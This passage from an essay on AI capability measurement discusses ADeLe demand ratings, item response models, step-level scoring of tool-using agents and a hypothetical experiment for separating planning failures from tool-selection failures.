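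| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 83.9% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Trained Llama model | 84.0% | 78.8% | 69.2% |
| Word embeddings | 80.5% | 74.0% | 48.0% |

The demand levels were no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but their scores fell less when the benchmark was new. This advantage varied by model. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the demand levels scored 71.0% on new benchmarks and the trained Llama model scored 70.4%. Guessing would score 50%.

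Microsoft's summary reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to be the ranking result for new questions from familiar tasks, which was 88% for GPT-4o and 87% for the Llama model. On new benchmarks, the results were 83% and 82%.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report results for simpler predictors that make the case for 18 separate abilities weaker than the main comparison suggests. A predictor that used only GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty, from 1 to 5, scored about 70% on new benchmarks, so separate demand levels added only about five points. A predictor with just six of the 19 ratings scored 74.2%, almost the same as the full set. One that used only unusualness, length and guessability, none of which is really an ability, scored 64.4%.

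The supplement by Zhou and colleagues also gives some evidence on how abilities combine. They compared each ability with the matching demand, converted the margins into chances of success, and averaged those chances in three ways. A plain average, which lets strengths offset weaknesses, ranked successes above failures 74.1% of the time. The figure was 73.8% for a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one chance is low, and 75.7% for a rule between the two, so the differences are small. The geometric mean ranks questions in the same order as multiplying the chances, so this also tests the all-required rule. But the printed formula includes guessability as one of the values, and guessability is 0 for an open question, which makes the whole geometric mean 0. Unless the software corrected for this, the test was unfair to the all-required rule.

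### Objections to the ratings and the list of abilities

GPT-4o, a language model, produced the ratings and might misjudge what makes a question hard, but Zhou and colleagues report that it agreed well with people. Five people rated 50 questions on each scale, then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, and the five people's agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 lowered the result on new benchmarks only from 74.7% to 73.9%.

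GPT-4o was also one of the 15 test takers, so its errors as a rater could be related to its errors in answering. The supplement reports that the correlation between these errors averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, and presents this as evidence that they are mostly unrelated. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 and partly cancelled out in the average. With 50 questions per scale, a correlation due to chance would usually be within about 0.28 of zero, and five of the 18 were outside that range. On some scales, the ratings may therefore depend more on GPT-4o's own weaknesses than the average suggests, though this matters less for the other 14 models.

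Another objection is that the researchers chose the abilities in advance. The 11 cognitive scales draw on research into people, animals and AI, and the abilities of language models may not divide up in the same way. Zhou and colleagues respond that their list predicts results on new tasks and benchmarks better than two rival lists, which scored roughly 56% to 62%. One of the rivals was Bloom's classification of learning goals. This comparison doesn't show that their list is the right one, since six ratings predicted nearly as well as 19.

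### Letting the data choose the abilities

The alternative to fixing abilities in advance is to estimate them from a table of many agents' results. An item response model with two ability axes gives agent *i* the abilities θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂, and gives task *j* a difficulty *d*ⱼ and a weight on each axis:

P(agent *i* passes task *j*) = σ(*a*ⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + *a*ⱼ₂θᵢ₂ − *d*ⱼ)

This is an offsetting model, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. A computer finds the values that best fit the table, and nobody has to say beforehand what either axis means.

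Unfortunately, the results don't determine what the axes mean. The same predictions come from replacing the two abilities with their sum and their difference, because

*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ = ½(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(θ₁ + θ₂) + ½(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(θ₁ − θ₂)

One researcher could describe the axes as planning and tool selection, while another could describe them as overall skill and a preference for one kind of task, and both descriptions would fit the results equally well. Cognitive diagnostic models reduce this freedom by starting from a table of the skills each task needs, then estimating which of those skills each test taker has. Their estimates therefore also depend on someone's list of abilities.

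Estimates of ability also depend on which models are tested. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies of language models, published within months of each other, one of which found three factors and the other only one. They think the results most likely differ because the studies sampled different models. The shortage of test takers is worse for agents, since few have attempted the same tasks in comparable scaffolds.

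ADeLe and measurement layouts avoid this by using many tasks instead of many test takers. A psychologist may get only 50 answers from one person, so a single odd item can distort a detailed profile. Zhou and colleagues had over 16,000 answers from each model. This approach is convincing for short text questions but less so for agents, because each attempt can take many calls and τ-bench's original retail domain has only 115 tasks.

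These models also assume that more of an ability never lowers the chance of success, which isn't true of a tendency such as answering when unsure. An agent that does this too rarely refuses tasks it could do, and one that does it too often invents order numbers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving each task a lower and an upper limit for the tendency. The chance of success is high between the limits and falls outside them. In the paper's experiments, tendencies and abilities together predicted results better than either did alone. A profile of an agent that calls tools too readily should probably include both.

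### Scoring the steps of an agent's work

ADeLe's published profiles provide little evidence about agents. The questions and answers are text only, and the models had no tools and no environment to change. The question ratings don't distinguish levels above 5, so ability scores above 5 are extrapolations. Those scores also depend on the assumption that success falls to zero by level 20, and the curve fitting gives that assumption as much weight as all the real data combined. Microsoft says researchers can extend ADeLe to systems that use images or act in the physical world.

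An agent's actions change what the rest of the task requires, and a rating made before the attempt can't capture that change, so new rubrics for planning and tool selection wouldn't be enough by themselves. When GPT-4o exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard too early, it turned an ordinary exchange into a problem of recovering from an error, and the policy may not have allowed any recovery.

Step-by-step scoring grades what an agent does during a task. T-Eval scores planning, retrieval, review and other skills separately by comparing each part of a model's tool use with a reference solution. If an agent has a sensible plan but picks the wrong tool at the second step, a whole-task grader records a failure, while a step-level grader can give credit for the plan. However, as in TerraBench, an agent may lose marks for taking a valid route that differs from the reference.

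Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, come closest to a full ability profile for agents. (This is a different Guo from the one whose team tested whether image agents needed their tools.) They used τ²-Bench's banking tasks to score 15 model services on seven operations, including planning, state tracking, action selection and recovery. They gave each applicable requirement 0, 0.5 or 1. They scored recovery only if the agent had made an error and had a chance to correct it. The table shows the scores of four services on a scale from 0 to 100.

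| Model | Planning | Action selection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 47.4 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 39.7 | 40.7 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same planning score, but Claude's recovery score was 31.5 points higher. Each model could recover only from its own errors, though, so the two may have faced different ones. The models' lower scores for action selection also don't show that they are worse at choosing actions than at planning, because the two operations have different requirements, and those for action selection may be harder to meet.

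Guo and colleagues also tried to predict these scores from seven tests that didn't involve an agent, such as scientific reasoning and finding information in long documents. They trained each predictor without one family of models and tested it on that family. The predictions were more accurate than using the average for all seven operations, so abilities measured outside an agent partly carry over. Claude models tended to do better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse. With only 15 services from eight families, these differences could partly reflect which other families were available for training.

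Adding the operation scores substantially improved predictions of overall success on the banking tasks. This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems because the operation scores and the success rates came from the same attempts. An agent that chose wrong actions would both score low on action selection and fail more tasks.

Labels can also overlap. GPT-4o's early exchange call was a planning error because it broke the right order of steps, but it also violated the policy, which didn't allow that action at that point. A person reading the log could count the call against planning, following the policy, or both. Separating the two reliably requires changing what the task demands and observing the effect.

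### A small test that separates planning from tool selection

Suppose a shop wants to know whether an agent's failures come mainly from planning or from choosing tools. It writes new tasks in which the agent must find an order, look up replacements, calculate the price difference and make one exchange. Each step after the first needs the result of an earlier one, and the exchange can't be repeated, so the agent can't find the right sequence of steps by trial and error.

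The shop then makes four versions of each task. In two, the prompt lists the steps in order without naming the tools, and in the other two the agent must work out the steps itself. Within each pair, one version offers only the tools the task needs, and the other adds similar tools that would do the wrong thing, such as one that looks up discontinued products. The pass rates below are invented.

| Version | Steps supplied | Similar tools added | Pass rate |
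|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 90% |
| 2 | yes | yes | 81% |
| 3 | no | no | 54% |
| 4 | no | yes | to be predicted |

Version 1 shows how often the agent fails for other reasons, such as wrong arguments. Adding similar tools cuts the agent's pass rate to 81/90 = 90% of its version 1 level, while removing the list of steps cuts it to 54/90 = 60%. Planning is therefore the larger problem for these tasks. The shop needs at least three versions to conclude this, because without version 1 it couldn't tell a planning failure from a general difficulty with the tools.

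Version 4 tests how the two abilities combine. If the agent needs both and they fail independently, it should pass 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 49% of tasks. If the two extra demands instead draw on one shared total of ability, as in an offsetting model, it should pass 36%. A result far from both predictions would suggest that the changes interact in some other way. For example, a long list of tools might distract the agent from planning.

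If each version used different tasks, the shop would need about 45 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 81% and 54%. It would need about 250 per version to distinguish 49% from 36% in version 4, mainly because the predictions depend on uncertain pass rates. Using the same tasks in all four versions would usually reduce these numbers, provided the agent starts each attempt with no memory of the others.

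The list of steps makes the prompt longer, so the versions without it should include other text of similar length. Every version must include the shop's policy, or the list might help by revealing a rule instead of a plan. Every task should require a change to the database so that an agent that does nothing fails. The shop should also read the failed attempts, because if most failures in version 2 come from wrong order numbers and not from the added tools, the difference between versions 1 and 2 doesn't measure tool selection.

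Testing the agent with one task length and one set of similar tools can show which demand lowers its success rate more, but not how much of either it can handle. To estimate those limits, the shop could vary the number of dependent steps from two to eight and the number of similar tools from none to ten, then fit a measurement layout. This would express the agent's planning ability as a number of steps and its selection ability as a number of similar tools. Repeating the test with a hospital's registration tools would show whether either estimate applies outside the shop.
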